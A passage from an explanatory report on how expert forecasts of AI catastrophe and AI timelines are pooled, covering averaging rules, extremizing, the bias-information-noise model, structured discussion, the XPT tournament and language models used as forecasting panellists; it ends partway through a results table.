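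LEAP could measure how much experts' errors overlap on questions that have already resolved. It would calculate the correlation between each pair of experts' errors across those questions, then compare pairs from the same profession with pairs from different ones. Suppose the correlation were 0.5 between two computer scientists and 0.3 between a computer scientist and an economist, and every expert's errors had the same variance. Averaging one computer scientist's forecasts with another's would cut the error variance by 25%, while averaging them with an economist's would cut it by 35%.

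## Mean, median or odds: how the pooling rule changes the result

Surveys of AI experts usually combine the answers into one headline figure, which requires choosing a formula. When all the answers are between 10% and 90%, the common formulas rarely differ by more than about three percentage points. But when some answers are tiny, as they often are for questions about an AI catastrophe, one formula can give a result several times as large as another's.

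### Four rules, one panel

Suppose seven experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers and divide by seven | 12.3% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest, then average the other five | 7.2% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 5.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the seven odds, take the seventh root, convert back to a probability | 2.0% |

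The geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the log-odds. For n experts with odds o₁ to oₙ,

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The highest result is six times the lowest, even though every row uses the same expert answers. The one expert who said 50% contributes 7.1 percentage points (50/7) to the mean of 12.3%, which is more than half of it.

### Noise on two scales

Averaging cancels noise without adding a bias only if the errors balance on the scale the pooling rule uses. Suppose the right answer is 5%, and a third of a large panel says 1%, a third says 5% and a third says 9%. The errors balance in percentage points, so the mean is right. The geometric mean of odds is too low because it averages log odds, and on that scale 1% is further from 5% than 9% is.

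Now suppose the right answer is 1% and the errors multiply or divide the odds by ten, so equal thirds of the panel say 0.1%, 1% and 9.2%. This time the geometric mean of odds is exactly right, and the mean is more than three times the right answer.

| Pooling rule | Right answer 5%, errors balanced in points | Right answer 1%, errors balanced in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.0% | 3.4% |
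| Trimmed mean (a seventh off each end) | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Median | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The median is right in both cases because it needs only as many answers above the right one as below it. But in a small panel it depends on one or two people's answers. If the expert who said 5% had said 1%, the median of the seven would have dropped from 5% to 1%, while the mean would have dropped by only 0.6 percentage points.

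For small errors with variance s² on the log-odds scale, the mean answer is approximately

p + ½s²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

where p is the right answer. The second term is a regressive bias, like the one from misread memories, but a different pooling rule can remove it. Misread memories shift each person's expected answer, so switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds does not undo them.

Nobody has measured which scale better describes the noise in AI experts' probability judgements. For very small risks, the noise can't be symmetric in percentage points, because a probability can't be below zero.

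### Extreme answers and stated zeros

If the most optimistic of the seven experts had said one in a million instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 2.0% to 1.0%, and the mean would have stayed at 12.3%. If the most pessimistic expert had said 99% instead of 50%, the mean would have risen from 12.3% to 19.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 2.0% to 3.8%. The median and the trimmed mean would have stayed the same in both cases.

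One person in a panel of n can move the mean by at most 1/n, or about 14 percentage points with the seven experts here. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit. An expert who says 0% gives odds of zero, which makes the product of all the odds zero. The pooled probability is then 0% whatever the other six say, unless one of them says 100%, which makes the result undefined.

Analysts who use this rule must therefore decide how to handle zeros. If the most optimistic expert had said 0%, dropping her answer would give a pooled probability of 4.7%, replacing it with 0.1% would give 2.8%, and replacing it with one in a million would give 1.0%.

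### Two reasons to extremize

The usual formula for extremizing a pooled probability p is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Extremizing a probability raises its odds to a power a, which is the same as multiplying its log-odds by a. When a is above 1, probabilities move away from 50%. With a = 2.5, for example, 70% becomes 89% and 20% becomes 3%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, first thought that pooled forecasts needed to be made more extreme only because noise near the ends of the scale pulls the mean towards 50%. This noise should not affect the median, but making the median more extreme improved it too.

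Their second reason is that each forecaster lacks some of the information the others have, as in the earlier example of judges with private sources. In Baron and colleagues' model, each forecaster allows for this by moving her probability toward 50%, multiplying the log-odds her own evidence suggests by a number c below 1. Setting a = 1/c reverses this adjustment.

The right value of *a* depends on how much the judges' evidence overlaps. If three of those judges all answer 70%, the right combined answer is 93%, which has three times the log-odds of 70%, so *a* is 3. For judges who share a single source, *a* is 1.

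Baron and colleagues tried the formula on forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. They used 80 questions with two possible outcomes and split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise. For each group, they looked for the value of a that gave the best Brier score.

| Group and rule | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
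| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The mean needs more correction than the median, and forecasts from people who know less, and presumably hold back more, need more correction than forecasts from people who know more. But the improvement is somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each value of a after seeing the outcomes and left out a question they considered misleading. The mean on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, so extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

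### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that if two or more forecasters are each calibrated but don't always agree, any weighted average of their probabilities is uncalibrated.

A short proof works for two forecasters with equal weights. Let p and q be their probabilities, m the average of the two, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Whenever a calibrated forecaster says p, the outcome averages p, so over many questions the average of py equals the average of p². The same holds for q. The average of my is therefore the average of ½p² + ½q², which equals m² + ¼(p − q)². That gives

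average of my = average of m² + ¼ × average of (p − q)².

If m were calibrated, the last term would have to be zero, which is possible only if the two forecasters always agree.

The last term is positive, so on the whole events happen at a rate above m when m is high and below m when m is low. "High" and "low" are relative to the overall rate of such events, which need not be 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) therefore argue for moving a weighted average away from that rate. Ranjan and Gneiting instead pass the weighted average through an adjustable curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, and fit the curve to past forecasts and outcomes.

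### Extremizing a small risk

The standard formula treats 50% as the neutral point, so it lowers every probability below 50%. With an exponent of 1.78, the value that suited the more expert forecasters' medians, ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or a similar catastrophe would become 0.5%, and LEAP's 62% for a deadly or very costly AI-driven event would become 71%.

But the neutral point should be the probability the experts would have given before they had their separate evidence. If L is their average log-odds and L₀ the log-odds of that starting point, the formula becomes

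pooled log-odds = L₀ + a(L − L₀).

For the panel of seven, the geometric mean of odds was 2.0%. With a = 2, the result depends almost entirely on the starting point.

| Starting point | Extremized result |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 29% |

Experts disagree about the prior probability of AI catastrophe, before considering the evidence, at least as much as they disagree about the final probability. An analyst who applies the standard formula in effect assumes that this prior is 50%.

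Extremizing can also enlarge an error the experts share. Suppose the right answer is 5%, but a shared blind spot leads every expert to say 1%. The pooled odds are then about five times too low. With a = 2 and a neutral point of 50%, the 1% becomes 0.01% and the odds are more than 500 times too low. If the experts all guessed too high instead, the push towards zero could happen to offset their error, but an analyst could not rely on this without already knowing the bias.

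The value of a has to come from questions with known outcomes, and a value that is too large makes the pooled forecast less accurate. On about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, extremizing the geometric mean of odds with a = 2.5 worsened its average log score from 0.370 to 0.386. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. On a slightly larger set, a = 1.55 improved the score from 0.370 to 0.350. The site's forecasters were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so even a value tuned on their own record could have gone out of date.

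Theorists have derived a factor of about 1.73 for large panels without using past outcomes. It gives the best worst-case performance, provided each additional expert brings less new information than the one before. Whether this condition holds for AI experts is unknown, and the theory still requires a starting point.

LEAP could tune the parameter *a* on its own short-term questions. That value would be useful for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but it might not suit forecasts of extinction, because the experts might share much more or much less of their evidence on that question.

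### Undoing errors of recall

Another way to correct a pooled answer is to solve the noise model's formula for P: P = (answer − d)/(1 − 2d), where d is the recall error rate. Here are the results for the panel's mean and median, assuming everyone has the same d.

| Assumed d | From the mean of 12.3% | From the median of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.03 | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 8.1% | 0% |
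| 0.10 | 2.9% | below zero |
| 0.12 | 0.4% | below zero |

For small answers, each percentage point added to d lowers the result by roughly one point. Estimates of d in experiments have ranged from about 0.04 to 0.25, so the panel's mean could become anything from 9% to a negative number, which is impossible for a probability.

The assumption of a common d also fails for this panel. If the model describes the expert who says 0.01%, her error rate can't be much above 0.0001, so a typical student's d is the wrong correction for her. Even with the right d for each expert, dividing by 1 − 2d enlarges every other error the panel shares, by a quarter when d is 0.1.

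The formula has one advantage over extremizing, which is that a panel can estimate d from sums of its own answers, without waiting for outcomes. But the estimate would have to be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point to be useful for a risk of 1%.

### The ESPAI timelines, analysed again

Pooling is harder when each expert gives a whole curve instead of one probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers to find out how much the published dates depend on pooling choices.

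The earlier analyses fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor and replaced them with flexible curves that match every point exactly. This made almost no difference to the pooled result.

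The pooling rule mattered more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. For example, among respondents who gave probabilities, the mean probability that every occupation would be automated within 20 years was 12% and the median was 2%, because a minority gave high answers.

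One could also pool the years instead of the probabilities, but the mean is then useless because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. The median gives the same curve either way, since the middle answer stays in the middle when years are converted to probabilities.

Adamczewski also merged the question about every task with the one about every occupation, giving them equal weight.

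| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116, not 2110, as the 50% date for occupations.)

Adding the occupations question accounts for at least ten of the 26 years between 2047 and 2073. For HLMI alone, the median respondent put the 50% point 20 years away when asked for years and 40 years away when asked for probabilities. A median over both groups must fall between these, so it can't be later than 2063.

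The median also makes the group look more certain. The time between a 20% and an 80% chance is 79 years in the first row and 55 in the last, even though the last row combines two questions with very different answers. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) studies this problem for whole distributions. When researchers average the curves, disagreement between experts adds to the pooled curve's variance, making it wider than the typical expert's. The median avoids this widening, partly because it gives little weight to people who expect automation very late or never.

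For occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. A mean of around 50% would match few people's answers, and the median could jump from one cluster to the other if a few people changed their answers. Adamczewski recommends showing the range of answers along with the pooled curve. In his combined analysis, the middle half of experts' answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

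He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. He could not use the geometric mean of odds on the original values, because in nearly every year many curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. When he raised every value below 10% to 10% and lowered every value above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean, so averaging probabilities in these data had about the same effect as capping each expert's confidence at 90%.

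### Extinction forecasts in the XPT

The choice of rule makes a larger difference for extinction. The table shows the pooled results for XPT participants' forecasts of extinction by 2100, each converted to a constant annual risk before pooling. It excludes the few forecasts of exactly zero.

| Pooling rule | All causes, per year | Equivalent by 2100 | AI, per year | Equivalent by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
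| Mean | 0.165% | 12% | 0.120% | 9% |
| Median | 0.029% | 2.2% | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.014% | 1.1% | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

For AI, the mean annual risk is 22 times the geometric mean of odds. For natural causes other than disease, where forecasts were lowest, it is 179 times. By comparison, the median AI expert's 3% is about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, so for AI the choice of formula changes the result more than the choice of group.

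Leaving out the zeros raises the geometric mean of odds. Most of the zeros came from superforecasters, so leaving them out also excludes some of the most optimistic members of that group.

A few high answers can dominate the mean. For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the median superforecaster forecast was one in a million, but the standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points, according to an exchange under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If 87 of 88 people answered close to zero, a single answer of 25% would be enough to produce that standard deviation and would raise the mean to about 0.3%, nearly 3,000 times the median.

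The tournament's early results support pooling in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. But many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Any rule that gives lower probabilities scores better on such questions, so those questions can't show which rule would be best for a risk that may be real.

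### Probabilities that must add up

LEAP reports medians for most questions, but Murphy and colleagues use means where panellists divide 100% among several outcomes, because the means still add up to 100%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the problem with the other rules using an example in which three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which will occur.

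| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |

Rescaling would make each of the last two rows add up to 100%. The post's objection is that the result for A would then depend on whether the survey also asked about B and C. If the survey asked only about A, the geometric mean of odds would give 32.5%. If it also asked about B and C, rescaling would raise that to 33.3% without any new information about A.

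LEAP's choice is reasonable, but comparing its figures across questions can mislead readers who don't check which pooling rule produced each one. The 23% for the rapid scenario is a mean, so a few panellists with high answers could have raised it, but they could not have raised the 62% for a harmful AI-driven event in the same way because it is a median.

### The case for the mean

The mean has long been the default pooling rule. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 1961 proposal and cites an earlier view that simple averages do about as well as more elaborate methods, but also notes that the mean is underconfident.

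The mean is exactly right if one expert has the correct model and each expert is equally likely to be the one who does. If one of two experts says 10% and the other says one in a billion, the probability is then 5%, and it would barely change if the second expert said one in a thousand. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the event should care mostly about the chance that the first expert is right. With the geometric mean of odds, the second expert could bring the pooled probability close to zero by giving a low enough estimate.

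This argument applies to the probability of a single event, but not to everything calculated from it. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 0.1% a year, again with equal chances of being right. The average risk for next year is 5.05%. But the expected waiting times are 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years, and a constant risk with that waiting time would be only about 0.2% a year. With several models, it is safer to calculate the quantity of interest from each one and then average the results.

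A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain. The mean is absurd here because we know the tenth person is wrong. Another commenter describes a case in which the tenth person is the only one who has looked up the answer, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone.

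### The case for the geometric mean of odds

When new evidence arrives, a Bayesian multiplies her odds by a factor that reflects the strength of the evidence. If every expert uses the same factor, the geometric mean of their odds changes by that factor too, so it makes no difference whether the update comes before or after pooling. The mean of the probabilities lacks this property. Suppose new evidence halves the odds of catastrophe for all seven experts. The mean of their new answers is 7.5%, but halving the odds of their old mean gives 6.6%.

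Defenders of the mean reply that evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. Someone who believes that one of the seven has the right model should give more weight to the experts who expected the evidence. With the new weights, the mean updates correctly as well.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* explains that the two rules also correspond to the two common ways of scoring forecasts. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Under the Brier score, the mean of 30% improves on picking one expert at random by 0.04 on average, whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. Under the log score, the geometric mean of odds, which gives 25%, guarantees the largest improvement. The difference between 0.01% and 1% matters under the log score but hardly affects the Brier score.

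On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the log score (lower is better) was 0.370 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.381 for the median and 0.392 for the mean. The geometric mean of odds did best partly because it tends to be more extreme than the mean, which helps when forecasters are underconfident. When each rule is extremized by its own best factor, the gap between these two shrinks from 0.022 to about 0.005. The calculations used only probabilities between 1% and 99%, so they don't test the rules on the very small probabilities that make their results differ most on extinction questions.

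For AI catastrophe, the choice of pooling rule depends mainly on whether very small answers reflect real knowledge. If an expert who says one in a million has strong reasons that others lack, the geometric mean of odds is the better rule, because it takes account of how small that answer is and the mean barely does. But the answers of college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment moved from 5% to one in 15 million when the response format changed. If experts' small numbers are even a fraction as unstable, the geometric mean of odds will mostly amplify that instability. The median is the safest single figure for a skewed set of answers, as long as the mean is reported with it for anyone whose decision depends on the chance that the pessimists are right.

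## What training, discussion and AI panellists change

Before pooling experts' answers, organisers can try to improve them by training the experts, letting them debate one another or choosing people with good track records. To find out whether these measures reduce noise or bias, researchers need a way to separate the two in real forecasts.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecasting performance into bias, information and noise. Their BIN model includes information because a forecaster can be free of bias and noise and still know very little.

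They illustrate it with two coin tosses and the chance that both land heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25% every time. If she sees the first toss, she should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her answers now vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects information. If she instead sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, her answers vary just as much, but the variation is noise. If she sees nothing and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36% every time, which is bias.

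Covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities rise and fall together, makes this exact. For a stated probability p and an outcome y, coded 1 or 0,

information = covariance of p and y,

noise = variance of p − covariance of p and y,

bias = average p − average y.

The average squared distance between p and y is the squared bias plus the variance of p − y. That variance equals the variance of p, plus the variance of y, minus twice their covariance. Therefore

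expected Brier score = variance of y + bias² + noise − information.

Suppose the forecaster sees one of the real tosses and one unrelated toss, and believes they are the real pair. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her information is 0.0625, her noise is 0.125 and her bias is zero. The variance of y is 0.1875, so her expected Brier score is 0.25. Because her noise is larger than her information, she would do better to ignore what she saw and say 25% every time, which would give her an expected score of 0.1875.

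The full model uses a scale without end points, because on the percentage scale a large bias leaves little room for noise. It assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of everything that bears on the event, is above zero. Z\* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Each forecaster has an impression Z of that sum. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z\*, information is the covariance of the two, and noise is the rest of the variance of Z. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything relevant. The forecaster reports

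p = Φ(Z / √(1 − information)),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability.

This formula is correct only for someone whose impression contains no bias or noise, so the model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without that assumption, nobody could estimate the components, because a forecaster who knew how noisy she was would allow for it, and her answers would look exactly like those of a noise-free forecaster with less information.

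Researchers can tell whether bias, lack of information or noise caused forecasting errors by comparing many forecasters' predictions for many events, but not from a single event. If the average forecast is higher than the share of events that happen, the group is biased upwards. If forecasts tend to be higher for events that happen than for those that don't, the group has information. The remaining variation is noise. The model makes one estimate of bias, information and noise for each group, treating its members as interchangeable and the events as independent. Assuming independence would be a problem for a set of AI questions, because one technical breakthrough could settle many of them.

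### A wider meaning of noise

Noise in the BIN model is any variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, so it covers much more than occasion noise. A forecaster who would give the same wrong answers every day has no occasion noise, but the model still counts her errors as noise if her answers are too high on some questions and too low on others.

If a whole panel shares errors that are too high on some questions and too low on others, the model also counts those errors as noise, although averaging the panel's answers would remove none of them. It counts overconfidence as noise too. A high noise estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that averaging will help.

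### Training, teams and superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They analysed yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and their main results used forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They coded "yes" as a change from the status quo, so an upward bias means overestimating the chance of change.

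The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial on probability, which advised them to look at similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. It also assigned some to online teams, where members debated forecasts but each submitted their own. At the end of each year, the top 2% became superforecasters and could work together the following year.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Improvement in the model | Due to noise | Due to bias | Due to information |
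| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, people working alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 7% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 12% | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Teams instead of working alone, untrained | 0.22 to 0.18 | 14% | 59% | 26% | 14% |
| Teams instead of working alone, trained | 0.19 to 0.14 | 18% | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 33% | 51% | 30% | 19% |
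| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 0.19 to 0.08 | 47% | 50% | 32% | 17% |

Noise reduction made the largest contribution in every comparison. This is surprising for the training, because the project designed it to reduce bias. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Someone who knows that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means 9 to 1 is less likely to use the two interchangeably.

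The shares depend partly on a convention, because the value of removing noise depends on how much information the forecaster has. Suppose a forecaster with no information answers 0% or 100% at random, for an expected Brier score of 0.5. Giving her perfect information but leaving overwhelming noise does not change her score, and removing the noise afterwards improves it by the full 0.5. If the noise is removed first, she says 50% every time and gains 0.25, and perfect information then adds another 0.25. Satopää and colleagues average over every possible order, which attributes 0.375 of the gain to removing noise and 0.125 to adding information.

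The evidence on noise is also stronger than the evidence on bias. Under the model, the probability that noise fell is nearly 100% for each comparison. The probability that teams reduced bias is at least 99%, but the probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams is only 73%. Superforecasters were also chosen for their good scores, so that last comparison doesn't show what would happen if people were selected at random and put in better teams.

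Superforecasters' actual Brier score was about 58% lower than that of untrained individuals, a larger improvement than the 47% in the model. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out, although they tested the model on simulated data and in a small experiment where they controlled each component.

Noise on the model's scale can turn into bias on the percentage scale. If the average of Z\* is μ\*, the average stated probability in the model is

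Φ((μ\* + bias) / √(1 + noise)).

For the untrained people working alone, μ\* was −0.89, which corresponds to events that happen 19% of the time. Their estimated noise was 0.91 and their bias 0.46. Noise alone would raise their average stated probability from 19% to 26%, and bias raises it further to 38%. Reducing noise can therefore lower an inflated average, even if the model's bias term stays the same.

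These results come from questions about the near future. Trained teams had a larger advantage over untrained teams one to two months before an event than in the final month before it, and lower noise remained the main reason. Nobody knows whether that pattern holds for forecasts about 2050.

### What different pooling methods remove

The same researchers then applied the model to pooling methods in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022). They found that the ordinary mean works almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people working alone, noise reduction improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. The mean also added some bias and lost some information, which together worsened the score by about 0.02, leaving a net improvement of about 0.05.

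The added bias is the familiar pull towards 50%. The probit average avoids it by averaging on the model's own scale. It converts each probability to a position on the bell curve, averages the positions and converts the result back, so it resembles the geometric mean of odds. This method reduced noise and left the forecasters' bias and information almost unchanged.

Two other methods improved all three components:

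- A Bayesian aggregator uses the spread of the answers to estimate how much of the disagreement must be noise. It treats some of the rest as separate evidence and usually moves the pooled forecast away from an assumed starting point, here 50%. About half of its improvement came from reducing noise.
- A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Traders who know something the price doesn't reflect can profit by moving it. In the one year with a clean comparison, markets gained more than any other method that didn't learn from past outcomes.

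Neither result carries over easily to AI catastrophe. The Bayesian aggregator reduced bias partly because the volunteers' forecasts were too close to 50% for events that usually didn't happen, so moving them away from 50% correctly lowered most of them. Like ordinary extremizing, the aggregator would also lower a 5% estimate of extinction, even if that estimate was already too low. A market on extinction also couldn't pay anyone who correctly bet that it would happen.

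For superforecasters, the more elaborate methods hardly improved on averaging. Satopää and colleagues infer that most of the superforecasters' disagreement was noise, with little private information left to combine. They found a similar effect in crowds built from members of the same team. The more the members had shared with each other, the less the Bayesian aggregator could gain. In crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, it did worse than the probit average because it treated noise as information. An organiser who lets a panel discuss a question therefore has less reason to extremize its average afterwards.

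Methods that combine forecasters' information helped more a few days before an event, when some forecasters had seen news that others had missed, than two months before, when forecasters were more equally uninformed. For forecasts made that early, Satopää and colleagues suggest giving people relevant base rates and then averaging their answers. That is sensible for next year's chip sales, but for an AI catastrophe, much of the disagreement among experts is about which base rate to use.

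### Private estimates before and after discussion

Structured methods of discussion try to spread information without letting the most senior or most confident person decide the answer. The best known is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A more recent one is the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Both begin and end with private estimates:

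1. Each expert studies the question and privately writes down an estimate with reasons.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates and reasons, usually without names.
3. In Delphi, each expert considers this feedback alone. In IDEA, the experts discuss it, and the facilitator asks for counterarguments and checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way.
4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
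5. In Delphi, the facilitator may repeat the feedback until the answers settle. In IDEA, the organisers normally pool the second estimates without asking for agreement.

The first private estimate matters because an expert who has heard a colleague say 80% can no longer give an independent answer. The second lets experts change their minds without having to admit it to the group.

Discussion can remove some noise before panellists even argue about substance. The LEAP superforecaster who gave his own probabilities instead of predicting the panel's vote would probably have found his mistake within minutes if he had compared written reasons with colleagues.

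There is some evidence that discussion among people also helps when nobody has private facts to share. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, cite two studies in which discussion improved the calibration of experts who had all received the same background material. People can notice errors in each other's reasoning even when they all know the same facts.

### Agreement without accuracy

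The four invented experts said 40%, 60%, 60% and 80% in spring, when the right answer was 50%. After discussion, each expert moves halfway towards the group average in the first case, expert A's answer of 40% in the second, and expert D's answer of 80% in the third.

| Experts move halfway to | Second answers | Standard deviation, in points | Squared error of the average | Average squared error of the experts |
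| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (first answers) | 40, 60, 60, 80% | 14.1 | 100 | 300 |
| Group average | 50, 60, 60, 70% | 7.1 | 100 | 150 |
| Expert A | 40, 50, 50, 60% | 7.1 | 0 | 50 |
| Expert D | 60, 70, 70, 80% | 7.1 | 400 | 450 |

The spread halves in all three cases. When the experts move towards their average, each typically ends up closer to the right answer, but the panel's average doesn't change. When they follow A, perhaps because she has the best argument, the bias disappears, and when they follow D, perhaps because he is the most confident, it doubles. Closer agreement alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

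Feedback also makes the remaining errors more alike. If the members of the large panel in the earlier averaging example all move halfway to its average, the individual part of their error variance falls from 325 to about 81 squared points. The shared part stays at 100, so the correlation between two experts' errors rises from 0.24 to 0.55. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) measure the wisdom of a crowd as the expected difference between individual error and crowd error. That difference also falls from 325 to about 81, so the panel counts as much less wise, but only because its members have already done part of the averaging themselves.

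The main danger is that panellists move towards an opinion because they give it more weight than it deserves. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes how people in social situations often adjust their views to match other people's, which reduces the diversity that helps a crowd. The Good Judgment Project warned its teams about groupthink and told them to look for opposing arguments. This may be one reason teamwork reduced their bias, and a panel without such instructions might do worse.

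Organisers benefit from keeping the experts' answers from both before and after discussion. The first set shows how much the experts disagreed before they influenced one another. Once some questions have known outcomes, organisers can also check whether the average of the second set was more accurate than the average of the first. A standard error calculated from the second set alone would be too small, because the calculation assumes independent answers and the experts influenced each other's answers during the discussion.

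### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT gave its experts and superforecasters far more time than most Delphi studies do. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were supposed to converge on good predictions but didn't.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If each group had given the other's estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI as much weight as its own, by averaging the log-odds, the medians of 3% and 0.38% would both have become about 1.1%.

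The lack of movement tells us something about the source of the disagreement. Occasion noise is an unlikely explanation, since it would scatter individual answers but tend to cancel in the medians of two groups. Differences in information are a better candidate, but people had months to share what they knew, and doing so should have narrowed the gap. What remains is mostly a lasting difference in how the groups judge this kind of question. (Some knowledge may also be hard to pass on in a written argument, such as a researcher's feel for how quickly her field is moving.)

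Karger and colleagues consider the result puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassment. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. This fits their explanation, but also a sincere belief that today's systems are fairly safe and that much more capable ones won't be.

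Their other evidence is harder to explain that way. The same people overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. After months of reading colleagues' arguments, someone with an unusual opinion about 2100 ought to know that it is unusual, even if it is reasonable to hold.

In the XPT, the two groups were about as far apart on AI risk after months of discussion as they were before. This suggests that participants did not simply copy one another, and that discussion did not produce the false agreement in the example of expert D. However, at least one group's median must still be far from the best estimate, and the discussion did not show which.

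### Many copies of one model

Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as panellists. A model can answer the same question fifty times in a few minutes, which makes it easy to average away its occasion noise.

Fifty answers from one model are like fifty answers from one expert, so averaging them doesn't remove the model's lasting deviation. Adding models from other developers could reduce it, but only to the extent that the models' errors differ. Those errors may be similar, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

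Schneider and Schramm tested whether discussion improves models' forecasts, using 202 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models first answered separately, then read one another's forecasts and reasoning and answered again. Some groups contained three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5), and others contained three copies of one of them. In half of the conditions every group member received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part of it. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast with the log score, where lower is better.

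| Group | Background information | Before discussion | After discussion | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 |
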